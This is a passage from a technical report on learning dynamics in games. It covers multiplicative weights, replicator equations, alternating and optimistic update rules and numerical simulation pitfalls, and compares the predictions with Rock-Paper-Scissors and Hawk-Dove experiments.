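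With more strategies, Z can have the larger effect on volume at some states and K at others. Cheung and Tao give an exact test for whether volume can shrink, to second order, at any state. Any two rows and two columns of a matrix give a number, the sum of the two entries on one diagonal minus the sum of the two on the other. Volume never shrinks to second order if and only if each such number for Z is at least as large in absolute value as the corresponding number for K.

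Rock-Paper-Scissors between two populations fails this test when w = 2 and l = 1. At the centre, the factor is 1 + 1.44e². But when both populations play almost only Rock and Paper in equal shares, the Z number for those two strategies is zero, the K number isn't, and the factor is about 1 − 0.06e². Games that pass the test by a positive margin have positive volume in the space of all two-player games, so volume growth isn't limited to exactly zero-sum games. For potential games with any number of players, the coefficient of e² is never positive.

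As in continuous time, a change in volume doesn't determine stability by itself. The fifty-fifty state of the coordination game is unstable even though area shrinks there. With e = 0.1, each step multiplies deviations along the line u = v by 1.1 and deviations across it by 0.9, so area is multiplied by 0.99. Cheung and Piliouras (2020) make the same point with examples in both directions. Growing volume in score space doesn't necessarily make the shares unstable either. Heads has a share above 99.9999997% whenever its score leads that of Tails by 20 to 40, so a set can spread across this whole range of scores while the shares hardly change.

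### Share times payoff over average payoff

Biologists had a step-by-step model from the start, and it isn't MWU. Taylor and Jonker set out a difference equation beside their differential equation. Suppose that generations don't overlap and that each individual leaves C + payoff offspring, with C large enough to keep the number positive. The next generation's shares are

new xᵢ = xᵢ × (C + (Ax)ᵢ)/(C + x·Ax).

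The change in a share over one generation equals the right-hand side of Maynard Smith's equation, the version that divides growth by the average payoff. A large C makes selection weak and the steps small.

In a single population, steps can destabilise an equilibrium that attracts in continuous time. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, the eigenvalues at the centre lead to the condition

C(w − l) > wl

for the centre to attract. With w = 2 and l = 1, it attracts if C is above 2 and repels if C is between 1 and 2, although the differential equation converges to it from every interior state. With w = l, it repels for every C.

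Losert and Akin (1983), in *Dynamics of Games and Genes*, proved that in partnership games, where both partners always earn the same, every solution converges to an equilibrium in discrete as well as continuous time. The proof relies partly on the fact that the average payoff can't fall, however strong selection is. This follows directly from an inequality due to Leonard Baum and John Eagon. For a polynomial P with non-negative coefficients, multiplying each share by the slope of P in that share, then rescaling so that the shares add up to one, increases P unless the state is at rest. If P is the average payoff x·Ax and A is symmetric, the slopes are twice the payoffs, and this procedure is exactly the map above. A rising average doesn't rule out a slow drift along a continuum of rest points, so convergence to a single state needs a further argument.

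*Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) extends the result to two populations with a common payoff matrix B, provided that every payoff is within s of 1, for some s < 1. The proof treats the two populations as halves of a single one. It assigns a small constant payoff to meetings within a half and subtracts the same constant from every payoff between halves. The two adjustments cancel, so each strategy's payoff is half of what it is in the original game, and the theorem for one population applies.

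Losert and Akin also proved that the map is one-to-one with a smooth inverse for matrices that aren't symmetric. With two strategies, this rules out cycles and chaos. The state is then a single number between 0 and 1, and the map fixes both ends, so a one-to-one map must be increasing. Each orbit therefore moves in only one direction and must converge.

### Steps that overshoot

Exponential weighting (MWU) doesn't have that protection. In the earlier single-population example, both partners earn 1 for choosing different sides of a coin and 0 otherwise, so Heads earns 1 − x and Tails earns x. Under MWU, the log-odds of Heads change by e(1 − 2x) each step. Near fifty-fifty, each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − e/2, so the deviation shrinks if e is below 4. If e is above 4, each step overshoots and leaves a larger deviation on the other side. With e = 8, the population ends up alternating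 between 98% Heads and 2% Heads, because most of it switches to the less crowded side at once. Under the share-times-payoff map, the multiplier is 1 − 1/(2C + 1), which is never negative, so the population never overshoots.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study this contrast in congestion games, where an option's payoff falls as more people choose it, using three models that share the replicator equation as their limit. The biological map converges for every step size. Proportional imitation may converge, lose stability or become chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Under exponential weighting, every mixed equilibrium becomes unstable when the step is large enough, and chaos follows unless the game has the same symmetry as the coin example.

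Chaos here has the meaning that Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke gave it. There is an uncountable set of starting points, and the orbits of any two of them come arbitrarily close and move apart again infinitely often. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval is chaotic in this sense if some orbit rises twice in a row and then falls back to its starting value or below.

The pattern is easy to produce. Suppose that Heads earns 0.25 − x more than Tails, so that the equilibrium share of Heads is 25%, and let the step size e be 20. A population that starts with 0.055% Heads goes to 7.5%, then 73%, then 0.019%. Although 20 seems a very large step, a step of 0.2 has the same effect if payoffs are a hundred times larger, because only the product of step and payoff enters the rule. A learner who doesn't know the scale of the payoffs therefore can't tell a small step from a large one.

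Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, had found the same difference between a linear and an exponential rule in games with finitely many players. With step size e, the linear rule multiplies a strategy's probability by 1 − e × cost, and the exponential rule multiplies it by (1 − e) to the power of the cost. Textbooks often treat the two as interchangeable. The linear rule converges in every congestion game with any number of players, even if each uses a different step size, as long as the factors stay positive. The proof again applies the Baum-Eagon inequality, this time to a constant minus the expected potential.

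The exponential rule fails even when two players choose between two bins and each player's loss is half the number of players in their bin. If e is within 0.00005 of 1 and both players start with the same mixture, almost all starting points lead to a cycle of length two. Chaos appears when the bins are unequal.

These two-player examples are more fragile than the population version. In the two-bin game, the players on the cycle each alternate between putting about 85% on one bin and about 85% on the other. A slight difference between their mixtures more than doubles at each step, so players who don't start exactly alike soon stop moving together. In a large population that all use one rule, there is no second player to drift away from, and the cycle attracts nearby starts.

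### Slow learning in potential games

With small steps, congestion games and other potential games should be the easy case, because every player's gain also raises a common function, the potential. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) confirms part of this by showing that the potential never falls if the step size e is at most 1/L, where L bounds how fast payoffs change as mixtures change. An FTRL move always raises the mover's payoff against the others' current mixtures, by at least 1/e times the squared length of the move. Players who move at the same time can interfere with each other, but the resulting loss is at most L/2 times the squared length. In the coordination game L is 1, so the common payoff can't fall with any step up to 1.

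A rising potential does not guarantee fast convergence, because FTRL responds to the whole history of payoffs. Suppose that strategy 1 has earned 1 more than strategy 2 in each of a thousand rounds, and that the advantage then reverses. With e = 0.1, strategy 2 starts the new phase with a share of about exp(−100), and the player goes on choosing strategy 1 for almost another thousand rounds. During that time, play appears to stand still, far from a best reply. Anagnostides and colleagues call such states spurious fixed points.

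In some games these delays compound, so that each switch of strategy has to outweigh everything before it. In two-player potential games with m strategies per player, FTRL can take a number of rounds that grows like 2^(c·m log m), for some constant c, to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than an amount that shrinks like a power of 1/m. This holds for every penalty that treats all strategies alike, including MWU's, and also for step sizes that shrink like 1/t^p with p < 1. Gradient methods, which respond only to current payoffs, reach the same accuracy in polynomial time.

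Fictitious play, in which players put all their probability on the strategy with the highest score, can be slower still. With n players and two strategies each, it can take doubly exponential time, 2^(c·2ⁿ) for some constant c. These are worst cases from games designed to be slow, and they don't contradict the older result that MWU with small steps converges in almost all potential games.

Outside finite games, FTRL may fail to converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues (2026) show this in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* for the continuous-time rule with the quadratic penalty, so step size plays no part. They construct an infinitely smooth objective on which two coordinates follow an ever tighter wave. Along the wave, the slope in other directions alternates between negative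 and positive, but the accumulated slope stays negative, so FTRL never moves in those directions. The objective never falls, but after a short initial phase there is always some direction in which it would improve at no less than a fixed rate. This can't happen in a finite potential game, because the potential is a polynomial. For polynomials, and for analytic functions in general, they also prove convergence to a single point that satisfies the first-order conditions, which in a potential game is a Nash equilibrium.

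### Why averages can still approach equilibrium

None of this contradicts the familiar statement that MWU "converges to equilibrium" in zero-sum games, which concerns averages over time. Adding up the steps of Matching Pennies from 1 to T gives

average of y − 1/2 = (final u − initial u)/(4eT).

The average share of Heads is close to one half whenever player 1's log-odds are small compared with 4eT. In continuous time the log-odds stay bounded, so the average's distance from one half shrinks like 1/T. Under MWU the log-odds grow, but by the earlier estimate only like the square root of T. With e = 0.1, they reach about 27 in 10,000 steps, which puts the average within 0.007 of one half, even though the share itself is near 0 or 1 for most of that time.

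For other zero-sum games, the argument uses regret. Over T rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1, an MWU player with step size e has total regret of at most (log n)/e + eT. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs cancel, so the sum of their average regrets bounds how much either player could gain by deviating from the pair of average mixtures. With two strategies, e = 0.1 and T = 10,000, each average regret is at most 0.101. A step size chosen for that horizon, about 0.008, lowers the bound to 0.017. With a fixed step size, the bound never falls below e, and Cheung notes that it's unclear from this argument whether the averages converge to an exact equilibrium.

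Real players must also pick a side of the coin, and this randomness adds its own drift. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) models players who each draw a pure strategy every round and update all scores against the opponent's draw. The equilibrium is no longer a rest point. In Matching Pennies with e = 0.1, the first round moves each player from 50% to 55% or 45%. In two-player games with an interior equilibrium, the players eventually spend almost all their time on nearly pure strategies, which is a stronger result than drift to the boundary. Their average strategies still approach an approximate equilibrium.

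In games that aren't zero-sum, low regret guarantees less. It ensures only that the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint choices from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite an example by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which players have negative regret at all times yet use only strictly dominated strategies, meaning that another strategy would do better whatever the opponents chose.

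Long-run averages can be predictable even under chaos. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) analyses MWU in a two-strategy congestion game with a large population. A natural invariant measure is a probability distribution over states that gives the long-run frequencies for a range of typical starting points. Where one exists, it determines the long-run averages of payoffs, social cost and regret, although nobody can forecast the state in a particular distant round. Some parameters lead to a single such distribution, others to several, and in some cases a stable cycle coexists with chaos.

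They also prove that if average play converges to the equilibrium, the average of any linear quantity equals its equilibrium value, but the average of a convex quantity, such as a rising cost of congestion, is at least as high as at equilibrium and can be higher. The gap can be large. In the coin example with e = 8, the population alternates between 98% and 2% Heads, so its average is exactly the equilibrium mixture, but people earn 0.04 per meeting, compared with 0.5 at equilibrium.

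## Choosing an update rule and simulating it correctly

The outward drift under MWU comes from the length of the steps, not from the replicator equation, so a different rule can remove it. The best rule depends on the purpose. A model of learners who actually update once a round should use their rule and step size, since the drift is part of their behavior. A simulation of the continuous equation can have the players move in turn, which preserves volume exactly. Rules that shrink volume, such as optimistic MWU, are suited to reaching the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, as is adding some form of friction.

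### Moving in turn

Under MWU, both players respond to payoffs from the same moment. Suppose instead that player 1 moves first and player 2 then responds to player 1's new mixture. In Matching Pennies, with log-odds u and v and step size e, one round is

new u = u + 2e(2y − 1)

new v = v − 2e(2 × new x − 1).

The first half of the round shifts every point (u, v) horizontally by a distance that depends only on v. This map is a shear, and its Jacobian has rows (1, 4e·y(1 − y)) and (0, 1), so its determinant is 1. The second half shifts points vertically by a distance that depends only on the new u. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (−4e·x(1 − x), 1), where x is the new mixture, and its determinant is also 1. A full round therefore preserves area exactly, whatever the step size.

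The same argument works in every finite game, because each move shifts one player's log-ratios by amounts that only the other players determine.

In 1996, Hofbauer proposed this scheme for the biologists' share-times-payoff map, with the first population adjusting at even times and the second at odd times. He advised against the usual differential equation solvers here because they ignore the equation's conservative properties. In his simulations of the battle of the sexes, the orbits seemed to lie on smooth closed curves. This surprised him because area-preserving maps of the plane usually have chaotic regions between their regular ones.

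Near the centre of Matching Pennies, the linearised rule keeps u² + euv + v² constant. Its orbits are ellipses if e is below 2, and with e = 0.1 the ellipse is about 5% longer than it is wide. Above 2, orbits escape. Further out, the product c = x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is no longer constant, but for small steps

c × exp(−eM)

nearly is, where M = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) is player 1's average payoff. On the orbit through (0.8, 0.5), M stays between −0.2 and 0.2. With e = 0.1, c therefore stays within about 2% of 0.04.

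Physicists have long used such schemes, which they call symplectic, to simulate planets and molecules. Symplectic schemes preserve the structure of Hamilton's equations, including volume. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, identified turn-taking as one of these schemes, the leapfrog method. They studied gradient play, in which strategies can be any vectors, not just probabilities, and proved that each player's regret stays bounded.

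*Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Kim and Bailey, 2025) uses the conserved quantity to find the equilibrium. Gradient play conserves this quantity exactly, and it contains the squared distance to the unknown equilibrium. If we set its values at two rounds equal, the squares of the equilibrium's unknown coordinates cancel, leaving a linear equation. With enough rounds, there are enough equations to solve for the equilibrium, even though play circles around it without converging.

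For probabilities, the results concern the regret of alternating MWU in two-player zero-sum games. The players' total regret is at most

(rise in the energy H + a constant set by the starting point)/e,

where H is the energy that the continuous flow conserves. Bounding regret thus means showing that H can't rise far. Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, obtained a bound of order T^(1/3) over T rounds. Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024), in *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*, added correction terms to H, of which the term in M above is the simplest case, and reached T^(1/5). The full series of corrections need not converge. Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, cut it off after a number of terms proportional to log T and proved a bound of order log T, for steps proportional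 to 1/log T. The average strategies are then within order (log T)/T of equilibrium, measured by what the players could gain by deviating. The standard guarantee for simultaneous MWU is 1/√T.

Turn-taking doesn't achieve this without a penalty. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), fictitious play with alternating moves can have regret of order √T.

### The implicit midpoint rule

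Another way to imitate the flow is to evaluate the payoffs halfway along the step:

new scores = old scores + e × F((old scores + new scores)/2).

The new scores appear on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving an equation. *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (Xue and Bailey, 2026) analyses the rule for gradient play in zero-sum games with unrestricted strategies. In that setting, the rule preserves the distance to every equilibrium exactly, for any step size. In two dimensions, each step is a rotation by 2·arctan(eω/2), where e is the step size and ω is the strength of the payoffs. As the step size grows, the rotation approaches half a turn, so the average of two successive states is close to the equilibrium.

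In Xue and Bailey's tests on random games with 20 dimensions per player, the time average under their rule had a mean error of 0.020 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.065 for alternating gradient play and 0.239 for optimistic gradient play. These results don't carry over directly to strategies that are probabilities. Under the quadratic penalty, the equation to solve changes when the set of strategies in use changes, so Xue and Bailey suggest starting with another rule and switching to theirs once that set stops changing.

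For the replicator equation, we can apply the midpoint rule to log-ratios. One step then changes volume by the factor

det(I + eJ/2)/det(I − eJ/2),

with J the Jacobian at the midpoint. With two populations, the eigenvalues of J come in pairs λ and −λ at every state, so the two determinants are equal and volume is constant. This also holds for a single population playing Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l, which has no players to take turns. In the three-player coordination game, the eigenvalues at fifty-fifty (2, −1 and −1) aren't paired, and volume there grows by a factor of about 1 + e³/2 a step, or 1.0005 with e = 0.1. Turn-taking gives exactly 1.

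### Optimistic MWU

Neither scheme converges to a mixed equilibrium, since neither shrinks volume. Optimistic MWU does shrink it in zero-sum games. It replaces the latest payoff in the score update by a forecast, twice the latest payoff minus the one before:

new score = old score + e × (2 × latest payoff − previous payoff).

If payoffs change steadily, the forecast is the next payoff. On a circular orbit, the step then follows the tangent at a point slightly further round the circle. That direction points inwards, which more than corrects MWU's overshoot.

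Near the centre of Matching Pennies, the linear equations u' = v and v' = −u become z' = −iz for the complex number z = u + iv, and optimistic MWU becomes

next z = z − ie(2z − previous z).

Solutions that multiply z by the same number λ at every step must satisfy λ² = λ − ie(2λ − 1). For e up to 1/2, the larger of the two roots has

|λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4e²))/2,

which is about 1 − e². The other root has a squared modulus of about e², so its contribution soon disappears. The distance from the centre therefore shrinks. The contraction lasts until e reaches 1/√3, about 0.58.

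| Rule | Area factor per step at the centre | After one lap near the centre, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MWU | 1 + e² | 37% further out |
| Players move in turn | 1 | same distance |
| Implicit midpoint | 1 | same distance |
| Optimistic MWU | about 1 − e² | 27% closer in |

Cheung and Piliouras extended the area calculation to all two-player games. Optimistic MWU depends on the last two states, so the usual determinant formula doesn't apply to it. They therefore wrote down a differential equation in which each score grows at the rate

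payoff + e × (rate of change of the payoff),

and read optimistic MWU as a step-by-step approximation to it. To second order in e, the volume factor is 1 − Ce², where C is the same coefficient that gives MWU the factor 1 + Ce². In zero-sum games C is a variance, so volume shrinks.

The sign of C reverses in coordination games, so optimistic MWU expands volume there. Cheung and Piliouras proved that the growth is exponential for small steps, as long as each player keeps at least two strategies above a fixed probability and no two-by-two part of the game is trivial. In this report's coordination game, the volume factor at fifty-fifty is about 1.01 with e = 0.1. Cheung and Piliouras describe the reversal as a kind of no-free-lunch result, but it matters less in practice than that phrase suggests, because the theorem applies only while play stays mixed. Most orbits leave fifty-fifty for a pure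 equilibrium under either rule, which a learner in a coordination game would want.

### How slowly optimistic MWU can converge

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that under optimistic MWU the strategies themselves, and not just their averages, converge to the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game if that equilibrium is unique. How long this takes depends heavily on the game. As *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) recounts, Yang Cai and colleagues showed that no guaranteed convergence rate holds for all games, because for any number of rounds, some two-by-two game leaves the players a fixed distance from equilibrium at the end.

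Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, traced the delay to play near the boundary. Optimistic MWU loses energy at every step, which brings play closer to equilibrium. But near a pure strategy, a change in scores hardly changes the shares, so payoffs hardly change from one round to the next. The forecast then nearly equals the latest payoff, and the rule behaves like plain MWU. In Matching Pennies, the coefficient of e² in the volume factor is about 640 times smaller at x = y = 0.99 than at the centre.

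When an equilibrium is close to the boundary, play must spend much of its time near the boundary. Let δ be the smallest probability in an interior equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equilibrium shrinks exponentially, at a rate of order exp(−1/δ), and that no analysis can improve the dependence on δ. If the rate were exactly exp(−1/δ), it would be about 3,000 times lower for δ = 0.1 than for δ = 0.5.

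In some games, every state that play reaches over a long period is far from equilibrium in Kullback-Leibler divergence. With two strategies per player, though, play reaches at least one state within T rounds where the players can gain only on the order of 1/√T by deviating, up to logarithmic factors.

For computing an equilibrium, the average strategies are a safer output than the last state. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) reports that under optimistic MWU, which it calls optimistic Hedge, each player's regret in a two-player zero-sum game stays below a constant however long play lasts. The average strategies are therefore within order 1/T of equilibrium after T rounds. The last state matters when someone has to use the strategy that the learner ends up with.

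### Friction

Friction is anything that adds a steady inward pull to the continuous equation. Dividing growth by the average payoff, as Maynard Smith did, has this effect in zero-sum games. Mutation also pulls inward. If a fraction m of each population switches to a random side of the coin per unit of time, the eigenvalues at the centre of Matching Pennies change from ±i to −m ± i, and the distance from the centre shrinks like exp(−mt).

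Forgetting works in a similar way. Suppose that old payoffs fade from the scores at rate k. The log-ratio law becomes

(log(xᵢ/xⱼ))' = payoff of i − payoff of j − k·log(xᵢ/xⱼ).

An entropy penalty, which lowers each strategy's payoff by k times the logarithm of its share, gives the same equation. The last term contributes −k to the divergence for each log-ratio. Matching Pennies has two log-ratios, so area shrinks at the constant rate 2k, and all orbits converge to the centre.

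Forgetting also moves the rest point, usually away from the Nash equilibrium. At rest, xᵢ is proportional to exp(payoff of i/k), which is a Nash equilibrium only in special cases, such as fifty-fifty in Matching Pennies. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) gives an example with drivers who choose among three routes. The Nash equilibrium shares are 36%, 55% and 9%. With forgetting at rate k = 1, the shares converge exponentially fast, but solving the rest-point equation gives a limit of 33%, 41% and 26%. A smaller k moves the limit closer to the Nash equilibrium but weakens the pull toward that limit.

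One remedy is to lower k gradually to zero. Another is to pull each player towards a moving reference strategy. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) combines an optimistic step with a move a small fraction b of the way towards the player's running average. The pull vanishes when a player's strategy equals its average, so Nash equilibria remain rest points. Near an interior equilibrium, the pull multiplies the distance from the average by 1 − b. With b = 0.02, this would reduce even plain MWU's growth factor from 1.005 (for e = 0.1) to 0.985.

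Savcı proved convergence near an equilibrium but only conjectured it from all starting points, for small b. In larger games, a strong pull made the strategies and their averages agree too early, and play stalled away from equilibrium. When b was small enough to avoid this, convergence in large games was still slow, with the error falling roughly as t^(−1/3).

Abdelraouf and colleagues found a form of friction that doesn't move the equilibrium. Their higher-order replicator dynamics keep the full running score and add a second score that reacts to recent payoffs. In their main example, a payoff received s time units ago counts with weight

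1 + exp(−s) + exp(−2s),

so the newest payoffs count three times as much as very old ones. Like optimistic MWU, this emphasises the direction in which payoffs are moving.

The theorem applies to games that are stable in Hofbauer and Sandholm's sense and have an isolated mixed equilibrium. If the second score responds to an oscillating payoff with a lead or lag of less than a quarter of a cycle, the equilibrium attracts nearby orbits. In one-population Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, ordinary replicator orbits are closed loops, but the linear equation for the example gives a distance from equilibrium that shrinks like exp(−0.37t). Convergence from every interior start is proved only for strictly stable games with a symmetric payoff matrix, which excludes Rock-Paper-Scissors.

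### A false spiral, and how to catch it

Euler's method is the simplest way to simulate a differential equation. It multiplies the current rate of change by the step size and adds the result to the state. Applying it to log-ratios gives MWU. When Matching Pennies starts at (0.8, 0.5), player 1's share of Heads returns to a peak of 0.80 on every lap under the continuous equation. The Euler values below are estimates based on the average energy gain over a lap.

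| Method | Start | Peak after lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, e = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Euler, e = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Players move in turn, e = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the replicator equation, the equilibrium does not repel and the players do not both end up close to pure strategies, but anyone who plotted only the first row would conclude that both of these things happen.

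We can detect the error from the constant of motion, x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which falls from 0.040 to about 0.030 in one lap in the first row. In games without a known constant, we can follow the trajectories from three nearby starting points and compute the area of the triangle they form in log-ratio coordinates, or the volume of a similar small shape in higher dimensions. For separate populations, this area or volume should stay the same while the shape remains small.

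Halving the step size also distinguishes numerical drift from real drift. Near the centre of Matching Pennies, it reduces the growth in distance from the centre from 37% to about 17% per lap, and this growth goes to zero with the step size. In one-population Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2, the centre does repel. Euler's method multiplies the distance by 4.4 per lap with e = 0.1 and by 3.9 with e = 0.05, and the factor approaches 3.35 as e goes to zero.

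Too large a time step can reverse the stability of a fixed point. With w = 1.1 and l = 1, the centre of Rock-Paper-Scissors attracts every interior orbit, but in an Euler simulation with steps above about 0.09, it repels nearby orbits.

More accurate solvers make smaller errors, but these can push orbits inward instead of outward. The standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method combines four evaluations of the rates in each step. With a step of 1, it brings orbits near the centre of Matching Pennies about 4% closer on every lap, so the equilibrium looks attracting. With a step of 0.1, the error is less than a millionth per lap. Hofbauer's warning therefore matters most for large steps and for very long runs, such as those needed to see the slow instabilities of games with three strategies per player.

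Plotting the orbit and its time average together also helps, since either one alone can mislead. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient play with a large constant step in generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors, where both players start with the same mixture. For almost all starting points, regret grows no faster than √T, so the averages approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. The strategies themselves keep cycling, so plotting only one of the two would hide either the cycling or the convergence.

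The last source of error is rounding. Double-precision arithmetic stores about 16 digits, so a share x above roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ becomes exactly 1, and the other strategy's share becomes 0 and stays there. Storing log-ratios such as u = ln(x/(1 − x)) avoids this, because double precision can store a log-odds value of 40 or 400. We can then compute 2x − 1 as tanh(u/2) without first computing x.

Cycles along the boundary reach this limit quickly. In one-population Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2, the logarithm of the smallest share doubles from one stay near a corner to the next. If the smallest share is exp(−5), or 0.7%, during one stay, it is about exp(−1,280) eight stays later, far below the smallest positive number in double precision, about exp(−745). A simulation that stores shares would therefore stop at a corner during its third lap, and the corner would look like a stable outcome.

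## Comparing the predictions with laboratory play and natural populations

Experimenters can check which way play rotates, whether cycles widen or narrow as the payoffs w and l change, and where the time averages lie. They can also compare continuous adjustment with play in rounds, and play within one population with play between two. Play in groups of people rotates in the predicted direction, but the cycles neither die out nor grow to the boundary as the replicator equation predicts. Other learning rules fit the play as well or better.

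### One population or two

The one-population and two-population replicator equations differ most sharply in their predictions for Hawk-Dove. In this game, two rivals want the same prize. A hawk fights for it, a dove gives way, and the best reply to each strategy is the other one. A single population should settle on a mixture of hawks and doves. With two populations the mixture is a saddle, so one population should end up all hawks and the other all doves.

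Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play this game in continuous time, earning money throughout each 120-second period. When the players formed a single population, they converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters split the same people into two populations with the same payoffs, play moved clearly towards the unequal pure equilibrium. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann also studied the difference between one and two populations in a continuous-time Hawk-Dove experiment, and their data largely confirmed the theory.

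These results agree with the theorem that no mixed state attracts all nearby states when the players come from separate populations. They are weak evidence for the replicator equation, because play also moves away from a saddle under many other rules that favour strategies with higher payoffs.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with eight students each. In their stable game, a tie pays 36 points, a win adds 60 to that and a loss subtracts 12. In their unstable game, a tie pays 60, a win adds 12 and a loss subtracts 60. In both games, gains and losses against Scissors are half as large. A third game is the unstable one with the Rock and Paper labels swapped, so play should rotate the other way. All three have the same equilibrium of 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50%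 Scissors, with a payoff of 48.

Each player played against the average mixture of the whole group. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mixture would currently earn, and players clicked on the mixture they wanted. Each session had 25 paid periods of 180 seconds, and players earned about $25 on average. In the "instant" treatment, a player's mixture jumped to the clicked point. In the "slow" treatment, it moved there at a fixed speed, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner of the triangle to another. Two other treatments split the period into 20 rounds of nine seconds, and one of these allowed only pure strategies.

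To measure rotation, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted crossings. Their index is +1 if all crossings go from Rock towards Paper and on to Scissors, and −1 if all go the other way. They measured the width of cycles by the average squared distance from equilibrium.

| Treatment | Stable game: squared distance | Stable game: rotation index | Unstable game: squared distance | Unstable game: rotation index |
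|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 0.014 | 0.86 | 0.044 | 1.00 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.039 | 0.64 | 0.112 | 0.89 |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.048 | 0.30 | 0.089 | 0.78 |
| Rounds, pure strategies only | 0.093 | −0.04 | 0.129 | 0.68 |

The direction was as predicted. The relabelled game, which the groups played only in the slow treatment, had an index of −0.94. In every treatment, cycles were also significantly wider in the unstable game than in the stable one.

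The replicator equation still clearly fails in the stable game. Near equilibrium the eigenvalues are −6 ± 15.6i, so each lap should end at about 9% of its starting distance from equilibrium, however fast people learn, and the cycle should be invisible after two laps. But one typical slow period had about a dozen laps, and in the later periods of the continuous treatments play stayed about 0.1 away from equilibrium.

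The unstable game has eigenvalues 6 ± 15.6i, so each cycle near the equilibrium should be about 11 times as wide as the last, and play should approach the boundary. Instead, the cycles settled well inside it. In 22 of the 24 continuous blocks, which included both games, the cycles were narrower in the last period than in the first.

Play in rounds gave weaker evidence of cycles, and in the stable game neither treatment with rounds had an index significantly different from zero. Other researchers later argued that the line used to count cycles missed some of them, and reported significant rotation in the treatments with rounds too. Sampling noise is a large part of why cycles are hard to detect. If eight people each drew a pure strategy at random with the equilibrium probabilities, their average squared distance from equilibrium would be 0.078, not much less than the measured 0.093.

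Time averages were close to equilibrium in the stable game. In the slow treatment they were 23.6% Rock, 26.5% Paper and 50.0% Scissors, though the small differences from equilibrium were statistically significant. In the unstable game, players' average payoff was between 49.1 and 50.7, above the equilibrium payoff of 48, because wide cycles produce more ties, and ties have a high payoff in that game.

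### Three hundred rounds against changing partners

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) tested the game in its familiar form with 360 students in 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group. After playing, each player saw only the two choices in their own pair and the resulting payoff. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1 and a win paid *a*, so *w* = *a* − 1 and *l* = 1. The value of *a* was 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, with twelve groups playing at each value.

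On average, players chose Rock 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of one third each. The groups' states still rotated around the centre. Wang and colleagues measured this rotation by adding up the angles through which a group's state turned and dividing by the number of rounds. They left out one group with a = 1.1 whose members seldom changed their action. Of the other 59 groups, 48 had a net rotation in the predicted direction.

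| Payoff a for a win | Stability under the replicator equation | Laps per round | Laps per round, conditional-response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | unstable | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 2 | neutral | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 4 | stable | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 9 | stable | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | stable | 0.018 | 0.017 |

At 0.03 laps per round, a group completes about nine laps in 300 rounds. The rotation was slightly faster in the second half of the session, so it wasn't dying out.

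The speed of rotation is a problem for the replicator equation. Near the centre, the equation predicts a speed proportional to w + l, which here equals a. In points, that means rotation 91 times as fast at a = 100 as at a = 1.1. But the experimenters paid less cash per point when a was high, and in cash the predicted ratio is only about 1.9. If anything, the measured speeds fell as a rose, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. The speed measure also ignores the width of each lap, so it can't test whether cycles grow or shrink.

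Wang and colleagues explain the rotation with a rule they call conditional response. Players stay or switch with probabilities that depend only on whether they won, tied or lost the last round. In the data, winners usually repeated their action. When a was 2 or more, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their last opponent.

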